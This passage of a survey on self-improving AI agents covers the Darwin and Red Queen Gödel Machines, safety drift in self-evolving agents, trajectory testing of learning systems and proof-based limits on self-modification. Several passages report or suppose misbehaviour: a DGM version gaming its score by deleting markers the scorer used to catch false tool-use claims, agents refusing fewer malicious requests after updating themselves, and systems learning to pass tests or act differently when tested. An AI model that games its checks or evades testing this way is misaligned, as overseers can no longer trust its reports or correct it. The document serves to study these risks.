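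The DGM could also satisfy a measure without achieving the measure's aim. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have used tools. One version improved its score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect false claims.

Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments in isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behaviour. However, the main experiments rewarded only coding, so a change that removed a safeguard would not have lowered an agent's score. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make problems worse from one generation to the next.

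Later systems choose parents differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tests and its clade passes 200 of 500, while agent B passes 45 of 100 and its clade passes 300 of 500. The system would usually branch from B, because its designers had found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how its descendants would perform. A snapshot evaluation records only the agent's own score, so it would rank A above B.

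### When the evaluator changes too

The DGM's tests don't change, so they stop guiding it once the best agents' scores reach a ceiling. Many kinds of work also have no automatic test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Cambridge, dealt with this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by letting the evaluator improve along with the agents.

For paper writing, the evaluator is an AI reviewer that accepts or rejects what the writing agents produce. The system keeps the reviewer fixed for a stage of the search, called an epoch, so that all the writing agents face the same standard, and develops rival reviewers in the meantime. At the end of the epoch, it tests the current reviewer and its rivals on an anchor, a fixed set of papers whose real decisions are known. If a rival does better, it replaces the current reviewer, and the system erases all of the old reviewer's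 scores.

Erasing the scores takes a lot of computation because the system has to judge many old agents again. Iacob and colleagues explain that without this step, the search would keep ranking agents by earlier reviewers' judgments. When they kept the old scores as an experiment, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking.

The anchor also limits how much worse a replacement can be. If each reviewer's estimated accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy, the new reviewer is at most 2*η* less accurate than the old one. For example, if the estimates are within 2 points, accuracy can drop by at most 4 points. But the guarantee covers only what the anchor measures. A reviewer could get better at predicting past decisions and still overlook a fault that none of the anchor papers contain.

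Changing the evaluator makes it harder to compare versions. Suppose one writer has a 40% acceptance rate in the second epoch, and its descendant has 35% in the fifth. The descendant may be worse, or the reviewer may have become stricter. Coding agents don't have this problem when they are also scored on a fixed set of tests. The writers have no such tests, so Iacob and colleagues could identify the best writer only within each epoch, and used a panel of four AI reviewers to compare writers afterwards.

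The panel accepted 40.5% of papers from the best writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed with a fixed reviewer. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so 40.5% is weak evidence of the papers' quality. The direction of the result is more trustworthy, because all four reviewers preferred the best writer.

Which system scored higher on mathematical proofs depended on the graders. When the panel included a grader from the agent's own search, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

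On the other hand, keeping an evaluator fixed also keeps any faults it has. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, and still agreed with the real decisions 80% of the time. A reviewer developed without this method accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

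In coding, where permanent tests exist, the new method produced an agent that passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluator. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the work as preliminary and proposes trying longer searches. Nearly all its measurements concern skill. To find out whether the later agents were also less safe, someone would have to run the same safety tests on the early and late versions.

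### Which findings have held up, and for which agents

Several teams have found that agents can become less safe by learning from harmless work. Das and colleagues used newer models than Shao and colleagues had (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna). They built a simulated personal assistant with an invented user's emails, calendar, messages and finances. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant did a series of ordinary tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off updating and gave the same safety tests to the assistant and to a copy that had never updated itself.

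The updates raised the assistant's completion rate in all but one comparison and led to safety failures in every comparison, while the twin stayed safe. But the researchers selected for this pattern by choosing safety tests that the twin passed and rewriting tasks up to five times to find ones that the updated assistant failed. The results are good evidence that self-made updates can cause safety failures, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

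*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) covers two other kinds of agent, one that completed long tasks on websites and one that did harmless jobs in a simulated household. The researchers measured how often attacks on each agent succeeded before and after it gathered experience. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that experience from benign tasks can reduce safety in both settings.

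The general finding has therefore appeared in coding agents, personal assistants, web agents and simulated household agents. Because the experiments used different agents and measures, they support the pattern but don't confirm any particular number, such as SEAgent's 55.3%. The evidence is broadest for changes to stored experience and written instructions. For agents that retrain their own weights, it comes mainly from Shao and colleagues, who did much of their work with models of 7 or 14 billion parameters.

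There is much less evidence about repair. Chen and colleagues found few studies that checked whether a fix still worked after the agent resumed learning. For example, Clerk might have used its note about mismatches to write a faster procedure for approving invoices. If the IT manager deleted the note, the procedure would remain, and Clerk might later write the same note again. The manager would have to find everything that came from the original mistake, because an attacker could use any copy that still worked.

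It is also unclear how far the findings apply to agents that work with images, screens or robots. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, found that researchers had designed and tested each self-improvement method in only one kind of setting. The survey is about performance, not safety, but if a method has been tested only on web agents, nobody knows whether it would have the same side effects on robots.

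Most of these experiments also differ from commercial products. The agents could update themselves without a developer's approval, and the tests often lacked the filters and permissions that a company might add. The weights of most deployed models still don't change with use, so the results on weights are mostly a warning about systems that companies may build later.

The results on memory are more relevant now, because products such as ChatGPT already have a memory. Strong refusals at first may not be much protection, since SE-Agent began by refusing nearly everything.

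## Testing the course a learning system can take

SE-Agent, the bug-fixing agent, refused far fewer requests for malicious code once it used strategies it had written itself. A test on release day would have missed this change. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed that evaluators test a learning system's behavioural trajectory, which is how its capabilities and propensities change as it learns.

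Evaluators would ideally test a system after every change, but this is impractical for a product that learns separately from each customer, because it soon exists in thousands of versions that each change daily. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose letting copies of the system learn under controlled conditions before release and using the results to predict how released copies will change.

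### From internal state to behavioural profile

Abacus is a hypothetical mathematics tutor for secondary schools. It should give hints and let pupils find the answers themselves. Its weights never change, but after each session it writes notes about the pupil, which it reads before the next one.

Each exchange turns Abacus's internal state, *z* (its notes, the conversation so far and its weights), into a new one:

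*z′* = *g*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*).

Here *x* is what the pupil writes, *y* is Abacus's reply, *r* is the feedback, and *g* is the update mechanism. Suppose a pupil asks for the solution to an equation, gets it, and gives Abacus five stars. Abacus may write "prefers full solutions" in its notes. The pupil has also learned that asking works, and will probably ask again. Abacus's replies therefore affect its future inputs, which makes its course harder to predict.

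The state is too large and too specific to be a useful description. Two copies of Abacus could have different notes and still teach the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise the state as a behavioural profile, *b*, much as psychologists describe people by a few stable traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. Abacus's profile might be three scores: how many algebra problems it solves, how often it gives away the answer, and how often it alerts a teacher when a pupil seems distressed. The trajectory is how these scores change over time.

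A profile leaves out particular facts and tools. If a teacher uploads the answers to Friday's test, Abacus could leak them even if its traits don't change. Evaluators also need to measure traits that nobody expects to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational style also made it mention goblins more often.

### Mapping and forecasting

Trajectory evaluation has two aims. Landscape characterisation maps the profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them under various conditions. Trajectory forecasting predicts where a particular copy is heading, given its present state and the inputs it is about to receive.

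The map covers more than *C\**(*B*), the best score that any modification within a budget can produce. Someone could probably fine-tune Abacus in an afternoon to give away every answer, but the firm would still not know whether ordinary use would produce such a tutor for one pupil in ten or one in ten thousand.

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the map as the main tool for accidental drift, and use forecasts to catch individual copies early. For deliberate manipulation, forecasts become the main tool, because the developer needs to notice that someone is steering a copy. The map also shows how close ordinary states are to dangerous ones, and so how much effort an attacker would need.

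### Six hundred copies of a tutor

The firm could test Abacus in five steps:

1. Create the histories. The firm starts 600 identical copies and assigns each one a simulated pupil for 40 sessions. A third of the pupils are patient, a third are mixed, and a third insist on answers and give five stars when they get them.
2. Let the copies learn. Each one writes and reads notes as it would in a real school.
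3. Pause and measure. After every five sessions, testers save each copy's state, switch off its note-writing and ask it 50 standard questions. They then restore the saved state, so the copy can't learn from the test.
4. Draw the map. The testers count how many copies reach each kind of profile, and from which histories.
5. Train a monitor. A separate model learns to predict a copy's later profile from its earlier state and the inputs in between.

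Pacchiardi and colleagues call the controlled setting a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Evaluators can write every input themselves, which suits repeatable comparisons and simulated attacks. They can also use simulated people who react to the system, or let the system choose its own tasks if it is designed to. Such a system might explore differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

Suppose the firm considers a copy a failure if it gives away the answer to more than half the questions after 40 sessions.

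| Simulated pupils | Copies that fail | Share of real pupils | Contribution to overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80% | 0.8 points |
| Mixed | 14 of 200 (7%) | 15% | 1.05 points |
| Insistent | 118 of 200 (59%) | 5% | 2.95 points |

The overall rate is 4.8%, or about 4,800 failures among 100,000 pupils. Insistent pupils account for three in five of these failures, so the firm might first change how Abacus uses star ratings. But the estimate for patient pupils is based on only two failures, and their true rate could be between 3% and 4%. Since most real pupils are patient, a rate that high would bring the overall rate to nearly 7%. The firm would learn more by running extra copies with patient pupils than with insistent ones.

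To train the monitor, the testers turn each copy's record into examples. One example might pair the notes after session 10 and the pupil's messages in sessions 11 to 15 with the profile the testers measured after session 15. With eight intervals per copy, 600 copies supply 4,800 examples. The testers should keep some copies out of the training entirely, because predicting the later sessions of a copy the monitor has trained on is too easy a test.

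The monitor's probabilities also need to be accurate, so that about one in five of the copies it gives a 20% chance of failing do fail. It should also warn the firm when a copy becomes harder to predict or its inputs look like an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example of such a monitor, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation.

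Five sessions may be too long between tests. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) compared testing intervals of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates in neural networks that learned a series of tasks. Frequent testing revealed that performance dropped sharply just after a new task began, then recovered. According to the paper, researchers had probably missed these drops because they usually tested only after a task was finished. Abacus could similarly get worse at algebra for two sessions after a pupil moves on to geometry, and recover before the next test.

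Current benchmarks for learning agents mostly have a narrower purpose. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve with experience. For instance, an agent repeatedly queries an unfamiliar database and then has to adapt when the database's structure changes. This kind of test can help show whether Abacus's notes make it a better tutor, but not whether they also make it more willing to give away answers.

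### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A monitor can work only if similar copies with similar histories develop similar profiles. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially. In weather forecasting, for example, meteorologists know the governing equations well, but tiny errors in today's measurements make long-range forecasts unreliable.

If two copies start a small distance *δ* apart, their distance after *t* sessions is roughly *δ*e^(*λt*). The number *λ*, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the difference grows. Suppose a forecast is no longer useful once the error reaches *Δ*. Setting *δ*e^(*λt*) equal to *Δ* and solving for *t* gives

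*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 per session, so a difference grows by about 65% each session. The firm knows to within 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, how often Abacus gives away answers, and will tolerate an error of 0.1. The forecast then lasts 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2 sessions. If the firm measures ten times more precisely, the forecast lasts 2 × ln(1,000), or about 13.8 sessions, which is only 4.6 sessions longer.

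Precise estimates also require many test questions. If Abacus gives away about half the answers, the firm needs 250,000 questions to get a standard error of 0.001, and 25 million to get one of 0.0001. Halving *λ* would extend the original forecast to 18.4 sessions without any extra questions, so the firm may do better to change how Abacus learns.

The comparison with weather is imperfect because the firm can copy Abacus's notes and weights exactly, while nobody can copy the atmosphere. A forecast for Abacus can therefore start with no error in the initial state. But the firm can't know exactly what a pupil will type next week, and in a chaotic system a slightly different question could have large effects later.

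Chaos would reduce the accuracy of the forecasts more than that of the map. The firm might be unable to predict which pupils will end up with a bad tutor but still estimate correctly that 5% will, just as scientists can describe a region's climate without knowing the weather on a given day next year. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that some systems with random transitions settle into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where they started, though the firm couldn't use that pattern to predict the next few sessions.

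### Why a thousand good runs can miss a bad outcome

The map can miss attractors, which are regions that a system moves towards and then stays in. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. If a system has several attractors, evaluators may run every test in one basin and never see the other attractors.

A simple rule can produce this. Suppose that before each reply, Abacus picks three of its replies from the previous session at random and does what most of them did. If it gave away the answer in a fraction *p* of those replies, the chance that at least two of the three did so is

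*p′* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A copy that starts out giving away 30% of answers goes to 22%, 12%, 4% and then 0.5% over the next four sessions. One that starts at 60% goes to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%. Any copy that starts below 50% ends up giving only hints, and any that starts above 50% ends up giving away every answer.

Suppose the firm runs a thousand copies that all start by giving away 30% of the answers or fewer, and every one becomes an excellent tutor. If the histories are independent, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of histories of this kind end badly. The firm has learned nothing about copies above 50%, because the test included none. Before a deadline, a real pupil might get Abacus to give away 60% of the answers. Under this rule, the copy would then keep getting worse even if the pupil never pressed it again. An attacker could push a copy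 above 50% on purpose.

With a real system, evaluators wouldn't know where the line was or how many attractors existed. A run that settled somewhere new would prove there was another attractor, but evaluators couldn't prove they had found them all, however many runs they did. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that chance events can knock a system out of a shallow attractor, while users' reactions can make one deeper. For example, pupils would deepen an attractor by giving five stars for answers.

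A system can have several attractors without being chaotic. Two copies of Abacus that start at 49% and 51% move steadily apart, but then each settles into a predictable pattern. A small change can therefore lead to a different outcome even in a system that is not chaotic.

### What researchers have measured

Pacchiardi and colleagues present both obstacles as plausible conjectures about AI systems that learn. The measurements so far come mostly from single conversations or training runs, not from months of use with stored memory.

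The most direct evidence of sensitivity comes from groups of models. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language-model agents discuss policy scenarios for 20 rounds. When the researchers used their own hardware and removed all randomness, exact reruns gave identical results. They then tried 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in wording or formatting. The discussions diverged, and the committees often reached different final decisions.

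Committees running on commercial services diverged even when the wording was identical. In one scenario, the rate of separation ranged from 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the committee's roles and mix of models. If these rates held, a difference of 0.001 would grow to 0.1 in 49 to 208 rounds. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this is chaos. Some decisions may instead have changed because the case was near the dividing line between two options, as with the copies of Abacus at 49% and 51%.

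Differences may also not grow smoothly enough for the formula to work. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the numerical form of a prompt and followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it reasoned. At first the model usually wrote the same words as it did for the unaltered prompt, and the internal difference sometimes shrank. Then it chose a different token, and the two answers quickly diverged. An exponential curve fitted these jumps poorly, so the researchers also recorded how many tokens passed before the first different choice. A monitor may similarly do better to estimate when a copy is likely to change abruptly than to rely on one value of *λ*.

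Chaos in the internal state may not affect behaviour. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes an artificial loop in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The loop had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step, so tiny internal differences doubled about every eight steps, but the model's most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle throughout. The text would have been predictable even though the internal numbers were not, which is a reason to forecast profiles instead of states.

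For systems that change their weights, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical networks diverge. The effect weakened rapidly as training went on. This is mildly encouraging because a released model has already had most of its training, but the experiments did not involve learning from users.

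Evidence of attractors comes mainly from conversations between models. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive and stayed that way. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other on controversial topics for up to 20 turns. Each model's conversations tended towards their own region, regardless of the topic. Repeating some debates with different random seeds led to similar regions, and so did replacing the supporter and opponent with neutral participants.

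Ko and Geiping also measured how well separated the regions were, but this is weaker evidence than the repeated debates. All eight models scored above 1, and the formula can't give a score below 1. Two models with completely overlapping, equally spread-out regions would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that.

Those debates suggest that each model has a characteristic attractor, which would make forecasting easier. They don't show that one model has several, a finding that would undermine the map, but Ko and Geiping cite other work that found distinct clusters in the conversations of one model, DeepSeek-V3. Ko and Geiping also found that a model's partner affects where it ends up. Claude Haiku strongly shifted other models towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If a language model plays the pupils in Abacus's sandbox, it may influence Abacus in ways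 that real teenagers would not.

Behaviour can also persist within a conversation. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked models long series of related questions. In one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying. These effects weakened when the researchers mixed unrelated topics. Some of the persistence may be due to neighbouring questions being similar by design. Even a model with no memory might refuse several similar requests in a row.

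This is more like a habit that fades than a permanent state. In Simhi and colleagues' simple model, the influence of the starting point shrinks by a constant factor each turn. For these refusals, the factor is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57, so 6% of the influence remains after five turns. Stored notes could make a habit last much longer, but the study didn't test that.

### Making a system easier to forecast

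Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers design learning systems to make these problems less likely. Each approach limits learning in some way.

| Design | What Abacus would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive updates | Let the influence of old notes fade at a steady rate | It forgets useful facts about the pupil |
| Gated adaptation | Stop learning after eight sessions, until the firm has tested it again | It can't adapt while it waits |
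| Pause and rollback | Return to an earlier set of notes when the monitor raises an alarm | It loses whatever it has learned since, even if the alarm was false |

With a contractive update, two copies that receive the same inputs get closer together. If their distance shrinks to 80% of its previous value each session, only 11% remains after ten sessions. Even if every session adds a new error of size *ε*, the accumulated error can't exceed *ε*/(1 − 0.8), or 5*ε*. For any fixed input, such a rule also has only one resting point, so it prevents both chaos and multiple attractors. But it shrinks useful differences too. If one copy has stored the fact that a pupil is dyslexic and the other hasn't, that difference also falls to 11% after ten sessions unless later input to the first copy repeats the information.

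There is some evidence that limiting memory helps. When Shimao and colleagues let committees see only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, divergence slowed in all four scenarios they tested.

The goal a system pursues also matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a curious system explores states that evaluators would otherwise miss, but may be more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to minimise surprise is more stable, but could settle into an attractor that is hard to leave.

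Other researchers want to limit how far a system can move from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum distance and retesting any system that exceeds it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, by researchers at Aether, considers switching back to the original model whenever the updated model's word choices diverge too far from the original's. Aether's researchers also want systems to keep their memories in ordinary language that people can read, edit and undo. This would make rollback more precise, because a teacher could delete "prefers full solutions" and keep the note about dyslexia.

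Developers might also watch the model's internal mechanisms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines checking, after every batch of updates, whether the 50 or so internal features that produce refusals are still intact. This could reveal damage before it affected behaviour, but researchers don't yet have reliable tools for following these features as a model learns. Such checks would also be of little use for Abacus, whose weights don't change.

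### Objections to trajectory testing

Some people argue that evaluators already do this when they fine-tune a model or try to provoke bad behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar but reply that current tests leave out information about how people will use the system. Fine-tuning remains the better way to learn what a determined attacker with the weights could achieve, but Abacus's developer can't use it to learn how often ordinary pupils will end up with a bad tutor.

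Retesting a system after each update, which others say is enough, works reasonably well for a product such as Composer, where Cursor tests one shared version before everyone receives it. Abacus has a separate version for each pupil. With 100,000 pupils, three sessions a week and 50 questions per test, the firm would have to ask 15 million test questions every week. Testing a random sample of 1,000 copies would let it estimate a 4.8% failure rate to within about 1.3 percentage points, but it wouldn't know which of the other 99,000 copies were failing.

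The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that a system under constant testing may learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe. Restoring each copy's state after a test prevents it from remembering the questions, but the developer could still create the problem by repeatedly choosing update rules that do well on the same test.

Output filters are an alternative that requires fewer resources, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to keep catching plainly harmful answers. But a filter can miss tendencies that develop after its designers set it up. Giving a pupil the solution to an equation is sometimes right, so no single answer from Abacus would look harmful, and the fault would appear only when Abacus gave the solution nearly every time.

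Another objection is that users can build new agents around a model, so nobody can test every combination before release anyway. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that evaluators need better methods for testing these agents, and see trajectory testing as part of the answer because many of the agents also learn from experience.

The most fundamental objection is that any general-purpose learning system may be chaotic or have several attractors, however carefully developers design it. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody can know without trying, and recommend starting with today's chatbots and agents. Aether's researchers leave open whether the obstacles can be overcome. Even if they can, a developer may prefer a system that learns faster to one that is easier to forecast, and developers are currently free to make that choice.

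## What can be proved about future versions

The firm could run any number of copies of Abacus, its AI tutor, and still miss the history that turns one into a bad tutor. A proof can cover every future version, including those nobody has run. The developer limits which changes the system can make, then proves that none of the allowed changes can destroy a chosen property.

A property that survives every permitted change is called an invariant. The proof works by induction and has two parts:

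1. The first version has the property.
2. If any version has the property, so does every version that a single permitted change can produce from it.

The second version therefore has the property, so the third does too, and so on without end. The developer doesn't need to know what the thousandth version will look like.

### A program that rewrites one part of itself

Suppose Clerk sends payments through a small program with three lines:

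1. Run *suggest*, a routine that reads an invoice and returns an amount and an account number.
2. If the amount is at most £500 and the account is on file, send the payment.
3. Otherwise, ask a person.

Clerk may rewrite *suggest* any number of times, but nothing else. The firm wants to prove that no version will ever send a payment above £500. In the first version, only line 2 can send money, and it never sends more than £500. Rewriting *suggest* leaves line 2 unchanged, so each new version has the same limit as the one before. The proof holds even if a later *suggest* is badly written or malicious, or never finishes running.

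The induction needs a stronger property than "no payment above £500". A program without the check in line 2 might stay within the limit today because its first *suggest* happens never to propose more than £400, but a single rewrite could let it exceed the limit. The firm's proof works because every permitted change also leaves line 2 the same and keeps it as the only route to the bank.

Those facts hold only if the rest of the system prevents *Suggest* from getting the bank password, writing to the memory that holds line 2, or adding accounts to the file. Even then, the proof doesn't rule out twenty payments of £500 to a fraudster whose account is already on file.

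*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an unconditional guarantee for a rule like line 2 requires something the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or an outside institution. If a program can rewrite all of its own code, some sequence of changes will rewrite any safety rule stored there. A built-in evaluator that vetoes bad changes doesn't solve the problem, because the program can rewrite the evaluator too.

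*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a process that carried a small set of invariants through six releases. A computer checked the core safety properties on a mathematical model of the system, but this did not show that the running software matches the model. Each new invariant came with deliberately broken models that the checker had to reject, to show that it didn't approve every model.

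### The Gödel machine

A system could also look for the proofs itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its rewards. They also define its utility, *u*, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

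*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep running the current one).

If it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. Suppose a rewrite takes one second and doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years. The machine only has to prove that the extra speed is worth more than the second spent on the rewrite.

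The right-hand side includes whatever the current program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite, so a proof that switching is better also shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, since a machine with contradictory axioms could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

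The proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. The axioms may be wrong about the world, and the utility may leave out something people care about. If Clerk were a Gödel machine whose utility counted invoices processed per hour, it might correctly prove that it should stop asking about changed bank accounts. A developer who wanted Clerk to keep asking would have to build that into the utility or require a separate proof that each rewrite preserved this behavior.

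A Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any rewrite was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by testing its rewrites instead, but it loses the guarantee that they are useful.

### Why no tester works for every program

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect tester that could read any new version and report whether it would ever do something harmful. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

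The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose someone nevertheless had a perfect tester for "ever sends a payment". To find out whether some program *Q* halts, she could write a new program:

1. Run *Q* in a simulation that has no access to the bank.
2. If *Q* stops, send £1.

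The new program sends a payment if *Q* halts and never sends one otherwise, so the tester's answer would tell her whether *Q* halts. She could use this method to find out whether any given program halts. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect tester cannot exist. The same argument works for any other action.

For example, *Q* could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. A perfect tester for payment software would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have tried to prove or disprove it for more than 250 years without success.

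Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave a more direct argument about viruses, which he defined as programs that modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of themselves. If a detector, *D*, could identify every virus without error, someone could write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* does not classify it as a virus. *D* would misclassify this program either way.

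Cohen used the same trick on two versions of a single program. Each version runs *D*, a supposed test for equivalence, on the pair. If *D* returns yes, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If *D* returns no, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. *D* is wrong in both cases, so no general method can always tell whether an update has left a program's behaviour unchanged.

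### Proofs about particular programs

Rice's theorem shows that no single method can give the right answer for every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, as the firm did with Clerk's payment limit. A checker can also return "don't know". If the firm rejects every update that a sound checker can't approve, it will lose some harmless updates but won't let a harmful one through.

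*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) examines whether a verified guarantee still holds after a system modifies itself, and allows any change that a computer could calculate. A developer can permit far fewer changes. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly recommends redefining problems that are impossible to solve in general and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

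Computer scientists have proved properties of programs that rewrite themselves. Most verification methods assume that a program's code stays the same while it runs. In 2007, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg published a method that instead treats the code as data that the program can change. A proof then has to establish which instruction a memory address will hold when the processor reaches it.

The method also allows local reasoning, so if a change affects only one region of memory, anything already proved about the other regions still holds. For the same reason, a new *suggest* can't affect the limit in line 2. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg checked their method with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and used it to certify a series of examples that run on ordinary processors or a simulator. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later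 ran an automatic analyser, itself proved correct, on several of these examples.

Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* proves the correctness of a program that generates new machine code as it runs. The proof accounts for the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of recent instructions that may be out of date after the code changes.

Proving properties of code that changes parts of its own instructions is still difficult. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a tool for doing this with real code, but the worked example is a toy program. For a realistic hot patcher, which updates software while it is running, the paper only sketches the proof.

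### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Suppose a future Clerk acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. Before handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*, Clerk must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. Clerk can take as given that the successor will act only when *T* proves the action safe, but it must still prove that if *T* proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

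This sounds like a modest thing for Clerk to believe about its own reasoning, but *T* generally can't prove it. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that

if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

*T* can prove □*P* → *P* ("if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P* is true") only when it can already prove *P*. Let *P* be "emptying the customer's account is safe". If *T* could prove □*P* → *P*, it could also prove *P*, and Clerk would be free to empty the account.

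The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, *L*, which says "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

1. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it proves *L*. Combining the two gives *P*. *T* can follow this argument itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
2. We are assuming that *T* proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □*L* → *P*.
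3. That is exactly what *L* says, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can confirm that it has proved *L*, which gives □*L*. With step 2, it proves *P*.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) calls the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" agents approve successors much like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Some safe changes will always lack a proof, which a cautious developer could accept. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because it prevents an agent from approving even a successor that uses the same standard of proof as the agent itself.

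Clerk could avoid the problem by checking all its successor's actions in advance, but then there would be little point in a faster successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

One partial solution is to give Clerk a stronger system, *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. Clerk can then approve a successor that uses only *T*. But the successor after that would have to use an even weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can begin a line of ten successors, but the tenth can't approve another by this method.

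*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors without this problem if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Limiting an agent's memory and computing time doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited resources.

The obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some results for such agents. The simplest is about an agent that chooses one plan at the start, covering every situation it might face. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify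 itself. It might still be indifferent between modifying itself and not, and an agent with harmful aims would have just as little reason to change them.

Real agents can't choose every action in advance, and an agent that decides step by step may fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine asking an agent to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the choice, and asking again. The agent always knows the rules and which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each.

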